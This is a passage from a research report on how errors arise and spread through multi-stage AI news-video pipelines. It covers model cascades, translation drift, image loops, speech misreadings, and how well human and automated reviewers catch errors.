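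A publisher therefore can't use the 17.2 figure to estimate how many bulletins will contain errors. In the same experiments, teams in which agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where structured figures are easier to verify. Independent agents, which did no checking, made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. Automated checks between models seem worth having, but these removed less than a quarter of the errors on average.

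### An experiment in which errors declined

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors became less common along the chain. They ran 500 cascades in which language models answered the same question in turn, half with two models and half with three. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers and wrote an updated answer. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored each claim by comparing it with reference facts and asking a language model to judge it. They averaged these scores into a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower means fewer unsupported claims.

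In the three-model cascades, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. They conclude that later models filter out unsupported claims but also remove some correct detail.

They also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of the claims and weakened another 19.4%, which brought them closer to the facts. It left 21.3% as false as before and made 7.3% worse. It deleted 11.4%, and another 3.8% were true claims that it distorted or needlessly removed. Deletion lowers a hallucination score as effectively as correction does, because a missing claim can't be unsupported. But if a model deleted the number of closed beds from a news bulletin, the score would improve while readers lost the information the bulletin was meant to report.

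The paper's tables show that the main result also confounds model with position. GPT-5.3's average score across the whole experiment, 0.417564, exactly equals the average of the first-position scores in the two-model and three-model cascades. Llama 3 70B's average, 0.272413, exactly equals the third-position score. So GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. The score could be falling along the cascade because later models correct earlier ones, or only because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3 in any position.

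Another test in the same paper partly separates the two explanations. Jamshidi and colleagues ran three-model cascades in all six possible orders, so each model came last in two of them.

| Last model | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

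GPT-5.3 scored about 0.417 when it went first and an average of 0.332 when it went last, so working from two earlier answers seems to have lowered its score by about 0.085. Replacing it with Llama in last place lowered the score by another 0.065. By this rough estimate, a little over half of the original fall of 0.15 came from position and the rest from the choice of model. A model that revised its own answer also improved, from 0.418 to 0.371, which suggests that some of the correction is real.

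The loss of accuracy, however, seems to depend almost entirely on the model. Accuracy was 0.789 or 0.791 when GPT-5.3 came last in the chain, about the same as when it came first. The trade-off the researchers describe between removing errors and keeping facts may largely be a difference between GPT-5.3 and Llama.

It is also unclear how much of this correction would happen with news. The questions covered ten textbook topics, such as photosynthesis, DNA and the Roman Empire. These topics appear many times in a model's training data, so it can recognise a false claim about them without being given a source. The training data cannot include the latest news, such as how many beds a health board decided to close on Monday. Even among the textbook topics, the average score ranged from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes.

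If a second language model corrected 35% of the script errors in the last section's worked example, which is a generous assumption, the script review would prevent about $2.60 of losses per video instead of $4.00. That is still far more than the 50 cents the review costs.

### Retelling a story without the source

Factual accuracy declines when each model receives only the previous model's text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate short English texts, including BBC news articles, into another language and back up to 100 times. After each round, the researchers split the text into separate facts and measured the share supported by the original.

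One article was about a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had fallen off on a bend and written off a passing car worth £50,000. The chain went through Thai. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000 after a large rock fell off it. By the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it, and by the hundredth the compensation had gone to a small car. The number 50,000 remained through all 100 rounds, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. An automated check that looked only for the right figures and ignored the currency would have passed every version. A checker has to confirm what each figure refers to as well as the figure itself.

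The rate of loss depended on the language and the model. With a small Llama model, news articles lost an average of 0.4 percentage points of factuality per round of translation through French and 1.8 through Thai. A small Mistral model lost 3.8 points per round through Thai. In chains that mixed models and passed through at least two other languages, the original supported about 5% to 8% of the facts by the tenth round. Rephrasing in English also lost facts, and the loss was fastest when three models took turns.

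These rates probably overstate the danger to a current pipeline. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and a bulletin might go through one or two rounds of summary or translation instead of 100. The conditions that reduced the loss are more likely to apply to such a pipeline. At a temperature close to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely wording almost every time, factuality dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or change details also preserved more facts.

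Tone can also drift, which matters for misalignment. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, five times for each combination of six models and three tasks. The models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step the researchers measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

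To find out whether texts converged, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If the slope s is 1 and I is 0, the chain preserves whatever it receives. If s is 0, every text ends up at the same value. For any s between −1 and 1, repeated chains settle at I/(1 − s), which the researchers call an attractor. The attractor is stronger when s is closer to zero.

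Toxicity converged most strongly, soon settling near zero. Rephrasing largely preserved how positive or negative the texts were, while continuing a text or taking inspiration from it changed this more. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them. Across all the measures, convergence was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it.

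A news site may not want its reports to become less rude. If residents shouted insults at a health board meeting, a script that reports a frank exchange of views has lost part of the story, even if the date, place and vote are correct. We can infer little from the drift over 50 steps about how much a single rewrite would soften the report. But Perez and colleagues found that the ranking of models can change along the chain, which suggests testing models in the chain where they will be used. On one task, Mistral's texts were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama model after one step, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic.

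### From words to pictures and back

Video pipelines also turn words into pictures. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o describe a photograph and DALL-E 3, an image generator, draw a new picture from the description. GPT-4o then described the new picture, and so on for 39 rounds. They started from 60 photographs of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants.

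In one chain, a photograph of a child playing with a frisbee on a beach had lost the child by the fifth round. By the nineteenth, it had become robed figures gathered beneath a mandala among the planets. Across all the chains, the original subject remained in 68.3% of pictures after ten rounds and 40.0% after 39. People, trains and apples lasted much better than fire hydrants. Drawing from a description lost slightly more than describing a picture did. Scores for how well words and picture match averaged 0.46 for descriptions against the pictures they came from, and 0.40 for new pictures against the descriptions.

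The toilet pictures were the most stable by the researchers' similarity scores, yet after the tenth round fewer than 40% of them contained a toilet. The model kept drawing bathrooms but left out the toilets. An automated check that scores how closely footage resembles what an editor approved could likewise miss that the footage no longer shows its intended subject.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (*Saying the Unsaid*, 2025) ran shorter loops with the same two models, starting from a written description. After five rounds, a single object had vanished or turned into something else in 26.4% of cases. They also ran 400 pairs of objects through the five rounds three times each, and in 246 pairs at least one object was lost at some point. In their examples, a cow became a pig and a cherry became a balloon.

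If the loss rate were the same in every round, these results would mean that each round lost the main subject about 4% of the time in Conde and colleagues' loops and 6% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' single-object loops. The first round may lose it more often, since Conde and colleagues found that pictures changed fastest at the start. Newer image models may do better. Generating footage from a scene description corresponds to half of such a round, and describing the footage in words to compare it with the script corresponds to the other half. The comparison can therefore flag good footage because the description of it is wrong.

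Using another company's model for the check may help less than hoped, because its errors are not fully independent of the first model's. Zhao and colleagues ran the same 400 pairs through systems from OpenAI and two Chinese developers, StepFun and Qwen. Between any two systems, the correlation in how well each pair survived was close to 0.5, so the systems tended to have trouble with the same pairs.

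### A rewriting step that users could not see

Some systems change a request before the main model receives it. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people. Users had asked for historical figures, such as German soldiers from 1943 and the founding fathers of the United States, and had received historically inaccurate pictures of people of varied ethnicities. Many observers attributed this to a hidden step that added words about diversity to users' requests. Google blamed tuning that was meant to show a range of people but failed to account for requests where a range made no sense, so the role of rewriting is uncertain.

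If the observers were right, the image model correctly drew what the altered request described, and the fault was in a guardrail that made sense for a request like "a doctor" but changed the meaning of a request for a particular historical group. A reviewer who saw only the user's words would have found nothing wrong, and one who saw only the altered request might have thought the user wanted those pictures.

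OpenAI, like Google, used this kind of step. Its documentation for DALL-E 3 described automatic rewriting that added detail to prompts and enforced safety rules. Both picture experiments above used DALL-E 3, so some of the drift they measured may come from the rewriting rather than the image generation.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree largely because only some of the later models had information that could contradict the error. Jamshidi and colleagues' models had the original question, several earlier answers and a good knowledge of the topic from training. The agents that received the outdated notice could judge it only by its plausibility. In the repeated translations, the model had only the latest version of the story, so it could not know that the bus had once been a lorry.

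Access to the source therefore matters more than the number of models that handle the text. In Jamshidi and colleagues' comparisons, a single model that received relevant documents had the highest factual accuracy of all the methods they tried, at 0.798 in one comparison and 0.815 in another. The three-model cascade scored 0.769. A news site could do the equivalent by giving the agency report to every model, which takes little effort and means that any of them could correct "forty" to "fourteen".

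A stage's effect on errors also depends on whether it revises content or renders it. A revising stage writes new content from what it receives, as when a model summarises a report or polishes a script. A rendering stage puts existing content into another form, as when a program prints the script as captions. A model that revises can correct an inherited error, but it can also introduce a new one. The translation and telephone experiments fit this pattern, because strict instructions, low temperatures and narrow tasks all reduced drift. The same limits would presumably make a model less likely to correct an inherited error.

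None of these experiments varied both access to the source and freedom to revise, so this explanation fits the results but has not been tested directly. It also accounts for the reviewer agents that let the outdated notice through, since they were free to change the text but probably had no evidence that it was wrong.

The line between revising and rendering depends on how much the input leaves open. Translation is supposed to preserve meaning, but a translator has to choose every word again, and small models make some of those choices badly. A description of a picture leaves even more open, so generating footage from one is, in practice, closer to revising than to rendering. For example, "a woman outside a hospital" doesn't specify her age, her clothes or which hospital it is, so an image model has to invent them.

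### Voice and avatar stages mostly render

A speech model given a finished script sets only the pronunciation, pace and stress, and an avatar model given a recording sets only the movements of the face. Since neither model is normally given the agency report or asked to improve the text, it is reasonable to infer that both stages pass factual errors on unchanged.

Speech and avatar models probably carry a script's factual errors into the finished clip. This is an inference from what the models receive and produce, and it could be tested directly. Researchers could plant wrong figures in a set of scripts, run them through several speech and avatar models, and count how many remain in the clips. The share should be close to 100%, because a speech model would correct a wrong figure such as "forty beds" only if it happened to misread it as the right one.

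If the inference holds, the assumption behind p^n is about right for this part of the pipeline, and any natural correction has to happen earlier, while language models are still working on the text. A publisher should not count the two rendering stages as extra chances to catch a false claim, however good the models are.

There are exceptions. A speech product that tidies up a script before reading it contains a revising stage, even if its maker sells it as a voice. A speech model can also change the meaning without changing a word, such as by reading news of a criminal charge in an amused tone. Captions that a program transcribes from the recording can contain a wrong name even when the script and the recording are right.

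The editor can therefore best check the facts in the text after the last model that can change the wording and before the first one that renders it. At that point she reads the words that the audience will hear, and corrections still take little work. If she approves the script earlier and another model then shortens it to fit one minute, the audience will hear a version she hasn't approved. To catch such changes, the site can keep a copy of the exact text the speech model receives and compare it with the version she approved. Generated footage needs a separate check, because her approval of a scene description doesn't cover the details that the image model invents.

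## Which stages of video pipelines produce the errors

In the worked example, halving the errors from the later stages was enough to make the script check cheaper than the final check, so a publisher choosing between the two would want to know how many errors each stage adds to a finished bulletin. No study found so far gives that count for a script-to-video pipeline. Researchers have measured narrower things, such as whether each automated step finishes, which qualities of a finished video score worst, and how often synthetic voices misread difficult text. Most of their test videos tell stories or imitate short dramas, so the rates apply only roughly to news bulletins.

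### What a better workflow fixes

In *DirectorBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored long videos from four systems on up to 40 criteria covering the script, the picture, the sound, how well these fit together, and technical stability. The paper calls these criteria checkpoints, but failing one doesn't stop any work. A program first identifies what a video contains and applies only the relevant criteria, so a landscape with no people gets no lip-sync score. A language model then assigns scores from 0 to 1, using tools that find cuts, measure motion and transcribe speech.

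The researchers chose four systems that organise the work differently, so that a pattern of low scores would point to a design choice. ViMax, the closest to the pipeline in this report, writes a script and a storyboard, generates each shot separately, joins the shots, and then adds music and voice. MovieAgent plans around a cast of characters. Dreamina turns each part of the user's request into a separate edit, and Kling's agent lays out the whole storyboard on a shared canvas before rendering any shot.

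ViMax scored 0.18 for keeping people, objects and settings the same over time, compared with an average of 0.405. Kling matched text and picture best, at 0.71. Dreamina followed instructions best, while MovieAgent scored 0.08 for preserving the user's requirements. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of workflow, because the four systems probably also use different video models.

Transitions between shots were weak in every design. Their quality averaged 0.256, and even Kling, the best of the four, reached only 0.356. The fit between picture and sound was also poor, at 0.416, while the systems averaged 0.71 for giving users what they had asked for. Fourteen human raters likewise put continuity between shots among the weakest features. The most persistent faults are therefore in how shots fit together, and an editor who approves shots one at a time would miss them.

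Chen and colleagues then ran Dreamina's workflow with six different language models directing it. The scores for the script and for the fit between words, pictures and sound changed noticeably, while those for picture, sound and stability hardly changed. A better language model may therefore improve the script, but the researchers don't report that it removed any of the bottlenecks, and they describe its effect as secondary to the workflow's.

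The evaluation does not measure factual accuracy. The eight script criteria include pacing, natural dialogue and originality, and the closest to a factual check is internal consistency. A script that gives the same wrong number of beds throughout would still be consistent. Videos in the education and news category averaged 0.489 overall, about the same as the other categories, but that score does not reflect whether the news in them was true.

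### Finishing a step and getting it right

*FRAMEWORKERS* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each step of a video system finishes. In this system, a directing model picks from 20 specialised agents and decides their order, and an assistant program passes files between them. The researchers ran 204 test cases with each of four language models, using placeholder files in place of the image, video and sound generators, so the tests show only whether the steps connect.

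With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 187 of the 204 runs finished. The agent that expands the user's brief completed 88.1% of its steps, the audio mixer 93.8% and the music agent 96.9%. More runs probably failed at audio mixing than at the brief, even though the brief had the lowest completion rate, because the test plans called for audio mixing almost three times as often. The published rates are consistent with seven of the 17 failed runs stopping at audio mixing and five at the brief. A publisher can compare stages by multiplying each stage's error rate by how often the stage runs.

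These weak points disappeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed all 204 runs, although five needed a second attempt at some step. The weakest stage also depended on the model. GPT-4o completed none of the steps that select highlights from footage, while GPT-4o mini did worst at audio mixing, with 76.3%. Of GPT-4o's 78 failures, 66 happened before the next agent started, because the assistant couldn't match the existing files to that agent's required inputs. All four models are now old, so a publisher that places a checkpoint based on last year's failures might be checking a stage that no longer fails.

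A completed step can still contain false content. The system checks that an output has the expected fields, that the file exists and that the content suits the task. A script containing "forty beds" would pass all three checks. Even a placeholder counts as a finished video in these tests. When Li and colleagues made 20 stories with real generators and Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the agents, 20 people rated the results 3.21 out of 5 on average. That was better than the two rival systems, but well below what a 100% completion rate might suggest.

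Code for animated charts can also run without errors and still be wrong. *DATAREEL* (Mahbub, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on writing code for an animated chart with subtitles, given a data table, a message to convey, a target length and a picture of the desired style. The 328 tasks came from real clips on 14 YouTube channels, many of them news channels. Claude Opus 4.5's code always ran without an error, while 7.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's videos had one. Yet an automated judge gave Gemini's code 4.50 out of 5 for correctness and Claude's 3.55. The judge was a newer Gemini model and may have favoured Gemini's code, but the researchers also found faults when they watched 25 working videos from each model.

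Some charts didn't move at all. Others had overlapping or cut-off labels, or started to move well after the subtitle that described the movement. Late timing can change the meaning of a bulletin. For example, if the caption "Tom Reid, charged with fraud" stays on screen for two seconds after the picture changes to Ailsa Buccleuch, the timing fault causes a combination error.

Extra planning and review also improved timing the least. Mahbub and colleagues split the work among a planner, a critic of the plan, a coder and a critic of the finished video, and compared the results with those of a single prompt. Two human reviewers preferred the divided version in 111 and 108 of 150 pairs. The first reviewer preferred its style by 132 to 13, but its match between subtitles and animation by only 80 to 44. The second reviewer's margin for that match, 61 to 43, was not statistically significant. In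 DirectorBench, the joins between parts also stayed weak in the better workflows.

The project produced one measurement of factual accuracy while building its tasks, when the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the figures off pictures of charts. They discarded the tables with obvious errors and checked 50 of those that remained. Of these, 44 were exactly right, and six had one or two values off by 1% to 5%. None of the errors reversed a trend. If a news site took its figures from a chart in a press release, such errors would enter before the model wrote the script, and an editor would have to look at the original chart to find them.

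### Tracing a fault back to its source

In *More Memory, Better Videos?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that when a clip showed the wrong person, the fault usually began at a stage before the video model. They studied generators that store frames from earlier in a video and retrieve some of them as references when a person or object returns. They tested these generators on 30 stories, divided into 2,824 five-second clips, and used an automated judge to determine which characters and objects each clip showed.

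One of the researchers then audited 224 cases from an earlier run, without knowing which retrieval method had produced them or what the judge had decided. For each case, the auditor looked at the character or object's previous appearance, the three retrieved references, the still image that started the clip, and the clip itself, and judged whether the right person or object was visible in each. A fixed rule then determined the cause from these answers.

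In 147 of the cases, the judge had reported that something required was missing or wrong. After weighting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers divided these as follows:

| Cause | What went wrong | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A correct earlier picture existed, but the system didn't retrieve it | 36% | 27–45% |
| Writing | The picture stored in memory was already wrong | 29% | 22–37% |
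| Synthesis | The references were right, but the new image or clip lost the detail | 7% | 3–13% |
| Judge | The clip was right and the judge was mistaken | 27% | 18–36% |

"Writing" here means writing to memory, not writing the script. Errors of this kind are inherited, because the system made a bad picture once and then kept copying it. Excluding the judge's mistakes, about 90% of the real failures began in memory or retrieval, so replacing the video model would not have been the obvious remedy for most of them.

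The rule favours early causes, however. If the references lacked the right picture, it attributed the error to selection, even where the generator might also have failed with a good reference. The 7% is therefore not the generator's failure rate when it has good material. The shares also varied with the retrieval method, from 1% to 18% for synthesis and from 13% to 45% for writing. Only one person did the labelling, although they gave the same answer both times for 20 of 22 repeated cases.

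Giving the generator a memory also reduced one kind of error but increased another. According to the judge, clips without memory contained 56% of the required characters and objects, and clips with retrieval contained 63% to 69%. But things that should have been absent, such as dead characters, appeared in 3% of the possible cases without memory and in 10% to 16% with it. In one example, a dead man reappeared because the scene mentioned his jacket. A newsroom equivalent would be a report on a health board's new chair that shows the previous one.

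Some of these visual errors began as omissions in the text. Chen and colleagues generated 62 scenes, without memory, in which a character returned after a long absence. When the prompt described the character's appearance, the character was recognisably present 98% of the time. When they removed the description, this fell to 57%. An editor can spot a missing description in the script, although a wrong face is visible only once the scene has been generated.

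A news site could trace its own errors in much the same way. It would need to keep the agency report, the script, the exact text sent to the voice model, the recording, the presenter clip and the finished video. When someone found an error, they would look for the earliest of these that contained it. The auditor took a median of 11 seconds per item, and checking a figure against a report would take longer. But the site would learn more about its own pipeline from even a few dozen cases than from any of the rates in this section.

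### Faults when sound and picture come together

In *MTAVG-Bench 2.0* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), failures across several joint models were more common in spoken dialogue, interaction between characters, mood, shot order and continuity than in emotional expression or background sound. People identified faults in short dramatic scenes from six generators, including Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, and the resulting collection has 2,466 videos and 45 types of fault.

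The dialogue category matters most for news. It covers whether the characters say the right words and whether the right character says them. The researchers instructed the models to use the supplied lines exactly, so any wrong word was an error the model introduced. The collection includes only videos with clear faults, so it is better evidence of what tends to go wrong than of how often an ordinary clip fails.

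Ordinary quality scores would not have revealed these problems. Grok Video 3 had the best automated scores for sound quality and for how well sound and picture matched the text, yet it failed relatively often on several of the human-labelled dimensions. In the memory study, none of the six measures of clip quality had a correlation above 0.17 with whether the required characters and objects were present. A publisher that ranks clips by technical quality and reviews only the lowest-ranked could easily miss clips with the wrong content.

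### Names, numbers and abbreviations

Synthetic voices read ordinary sentences very well. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports that a new speech model had a word error rate of 1.54% on a standard English test. Recordings of real people scored 2.14% on the same test because of transcription mistakes.

The same model did far worse on text that a reader has to interpret before saying it aloud. Its developers collected 1,375 English and Chinese examples with dates, prices, abbreviations, codes, formulas and units. The model read 65.7% of the English examples and 68.7% of the Chinese ones correctly, the best overall results among the six models compared. In English, it read 82.8% correctly for money and 78.2% for numbers, dates and times, but only 59.4% for abbreviations and 45.1% for formulas, units and symbols. This was the developers' own test, it concentrated on difficult cases, and it left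 out the leading commercial voices. Still, a model with a low overall word error rate can misread many of the few words that contain the facts.

In Luo's test of seven commercial products on Chinese news text, accuracy varied widely by product and type of text. All seven read every percentage correctly, and together they read 86.5% of abbreviations correctly. They read only 23% of sports scores correctly and 49% clearly wrong, usually because the voice read a score such as 96-91 as a range; the speech recognisers' results were inconclusive for the rest. The best product read 99.6% of the scores correctly but only 57% of units, and four of the others read no scores correctly. Testing the particular voice on the kinds of text the site publishes is therefore more useful than a general warning that voices misread numbers.

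The best product's overall score of 88% also understates its accuracy. Luo counted 34 of its 992 items as misread and 86 as unresolved, so it misread between about 3% and 12%, depending on how many of the unresolved items were wrong. A bulletin with three such items would contain an average of 0.10 to 0.36 misreadings, more than the 0.08 errors that the worked example allowed for all the later stages together. Most bulletins would do better, because the test concentrated on forms that cause trouble. It also ruled out rewriting the text or adding hints about pronunciation. A site can prevent some of these errors while the story is still text by writing "fourteen" instead of "14" and spelling out units and scores.

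Errors in names are harder to trace to a stage. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that hold spoken conversations, reports that all the models mispronounced names and codes, with wrong letters, missing digits and added sounds. *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) finds that numbers, names and words from a second language affect errors more than sentence length does. Its examples include confusion between "Elon Musk" and "Trump", and between "Starlink" and "Stalin".

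According to the same study, some apparent errors come from the speech recogniser. If a voice reads a number correctly but the recogniser writes it in digits, a simple comparison with the spelled-out text counts this as a mistake. Someone therefore has to listen to a flagged recording before the site pays to remake it.

### Errors by stage

The table below lists the best available figures. Generated footage has its own rows because it can come from a separate model. Many cells have no figure (marked "No rate") because the benchmarks measure craft far more than truth or harm.

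| Stage | Typical introduced error | Best available rate | Visible in the script? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | False claim or wrong figure | No rate | Yes, when compared with the source |
| Script | Slant or abuse | No rate | Yes, when compared with the publisher's rules |
| Script | Figure misread from a chart | Mahbub and colleagues: 6 of 50 tables had a value 1–5% off | Yes, when compared with the chart |
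| Voice | Misread score, unit or abbreviation | Luo: 3–12% of difficult items for the best product, in Chinese. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*: 34% for the best model, in English | No, but the risky written form is |
| Voice | Mispronounced name | No rate | No, but the name is |
| Avatar | Lips out of time, or the wrong face speaking | No rate | No |
| Footage | Required person or object missing | Chen and colleagues, on memory: 31% with the best retrieval method | No, but a missing description is |
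| Footage | Unwanted person or object present | Chen and colleagues, on memory: 3% without memory, 10–16% with retrieval | No |
| Compositing | Poor join between shots | Chen and colleagues, in DirectorBench: best score 0.36 out of 1, which is not an error rate | No |
| Compositing | Subtitle out of step with the picture | No rate | No |
| Compositing | True caption over the wrong face | No rate | No |

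Apart from the chart figures, every measured error in the table is one that an editor can't see in the script. This doesn't mean that the later stages cause most of the errors, because video researchers have tested voices and pictures but mostly haven't tested the accuracy of scripts. The closest evidence on scripts is the last section's finding that a single language model with relevant documents reached a factual accuracy of about 0.8. However, that model was answering textbook questions, which is different from condensing a supplied 400-word agency report.

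## How well people and automated checkers catch errors in text, audio and video

The worked example assumed that an editor catches 80% of the errors in a script and 60% to 70% of those in a finished video. In the most comparable studies, human reviewers caught between 39% and almost 90% of errors, depending on the task and on what they could compare the work with. Catch rates for automated checkers vary even more, and it is easier to estimate how long a check takes than how many errors it will catch.

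### How long each check takes

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. The presenter speaks 150 words in the one-minute bulletin, so the editor can read the script in about 38 seconds, compared with 60 seconds to watch the video once.

Much of this advantage disappears when she checks the facts, because she also has to spend 1 minute 41 seconds reading the 400-word agency report, whichever version of the bulletin she compares it with.

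| Check | One bulletin | 100 bulletins |
|---|---|---|
| Read the script | 38 s | 1 h 3 min |
| Watch the video once | 1 min | 1 h 40 min |
| Read the report and the script | 2 min 19 s | 3 h 51 min |
| Read the report and watch the video once | 2 min 41 s | 4 h 28 min |
| The same, replaying six details for ten seconds each | 3 min 41 s | 6 h 8 min |

These times assume average reading speed and no pauses for thought. Replaying makes the biggest difference. To confirm a figure in the script, she can glance back at it, but in the video she has to stop, find the place and listen again. She can also search the script for every mention of "Reid" in a second, or put it next to the report with the figures highlighted. A transcript gives a recording some of these advantages, but speech recognisers add their own mistakes.

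Faster playback would save some time. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, listeners still understand speech well at up to 275 words per minute, and at that speed the bulletin would last 33 seconds. But noticing that one name in a sentence is wrong is harder than understanding the sentence, and speeding up the video alters the pronunciation and timing the editor is supposed to check.

These reading times change one result of the worked example, which allowed the editor one minute per script. That is enough only if a program has marked each name and figure and the matching place in the agency report. If she has to read both texts in full, 100 scripts take 231 of her 300 minutes and leave time for 23 final reviews instead of 66. Rework and escaped errors would then cost about $427, compared with $361 if she skipped the scripts and spent three minutes on every finished video. With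 the example's other figures unchanged, checking the scripts first costs less than skipping them only if each script takes her less than about 100 seconds.

Reading the agency report is the slowest part of checking either the script or the video, so it helps to check both in one sitting. Reading the report once, then reading the script and watching the video, takes 3 minutes 19 seconds, while two separate sessions take five minutes. This works only if the video is ready while the reviewer still remembers the report.

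### What human reviewers miss

No experiment found so far gives reviewers the same errors in a script, a recording and a video, so any difference in catch rate between the media has to be inferred. Some errors exist in only one medium. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published from 2020 to 2023. In 23 of them, Nikkei had printed the wrong characters but ones with the same pronunciation as the right ones, often in a person's name. Those mistakes would be inaudible if the text were read aloud, while a mispronunciation such as "BUCK-lutch" would not show in a script.

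The corrections also show what kinds of error get past editors in text. Of these, 121 fixed a wrong word, including 57 wrong names of people, places, organisations and the like, and 79 fixed a wrong number, date or unit. Only four fixed grammar. Most of the sentences that got past editors were well written, and a wrong figure can look as plausible as the right one, as when a company's capital was given as 30 million yen instead of 35 million. The corrections can't be used to calculate a catch rate because they leave out errors that editors caught and errors that nobody noticed.

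The closest recent experiment for estimating a catch rate involves computer code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that an automated check detected in two others, and had a fault that the check missed in the remaining two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, so they had reason to look further.

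Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 undetected faults for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An editor's confidence in a bulletin may therefore be a poor guide to whether it is free of errors. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the fault. Beginners resolved 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

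The rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. Practice may explain some of the increase, but a news site could easily give its editor the same kind of feedback by telling her which errors she missed.

Alertness seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 previously undetected faults that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Four of every six tasks in this experiment had a fault, so an editor whose pipeline gets nine out of ten bulletins right would see much longer runs of good work than the participants did.

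*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for these rare cases, because supervising a system erodes the skills needed to supervise it. It recommends measuring how well oversight works. A site could do this by planting a few known errors among the day's bulletins, which might also keep the editor alert. The site would need a reliable way to remove them before publication.

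Reviewers do much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who check their own notes may be helped by remembering the appointment. The news editor didn't attend the health board's meeting, so they have to rely on the agency report instead.

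The same review warns that omissions can be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. If the agency report included Tom Reid's denial of the fraud charge and the script left it out, every sentence in the script would still be correct. The editor would be more likely to notice the omission if she listed the report's essential points before reading the script and ticked them off as she read.

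### Telling whether a clip is synthetic

Studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated media don't measure how well people catch errors, because a bulletin can be accurate or false whether its presenter is synthetic or human. The editor already knows that a pipeline made her bulletins, so she doesn't need to work that out.

People are generally poor at telling whether content was made by AI. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies, 17 of which, with 2,285 participants in total, could not show with confidence that people did better than chance. In six experiments cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), 4,600 people recognised AI-written descriptions of a person 50% to 52% of the time, and training in another study raised accuracy only to about 55%. These figures suggest that a false sentence from a model won't stand out by sounding artificial, but they don't measure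 how often people catch wrong names and numbers.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This leads to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. An editor makes a commission error if she approves "forty beds" because a program marked the figure as correct, even though she has seen "14" in the report. If she never looks at the photograph because the program raised no warning, she makes an omission error.

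*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The product was imaginary, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice and does not measure how often a real system is wrong.

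*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but wrong support made them less accurate than they were with no support. So whether an editor should see a checker's verdict depends heavily on how often the checker is right.

The effort of making a correction also affects whether people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. The researchers required only some participants to supply a correction when they marked a suggestion as wrong, and those participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

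A news site might therefore let the editor reject a bulletin with one click and leave the repair to someone else. The experiment by Beck and colleagues also suggests a disadvantage of checking late. If rejecting a finished video means more rework for the editor, she may be more willing to let a doubtful figure pass than in a script. They didn't test this, since their participants only had to correct figures.

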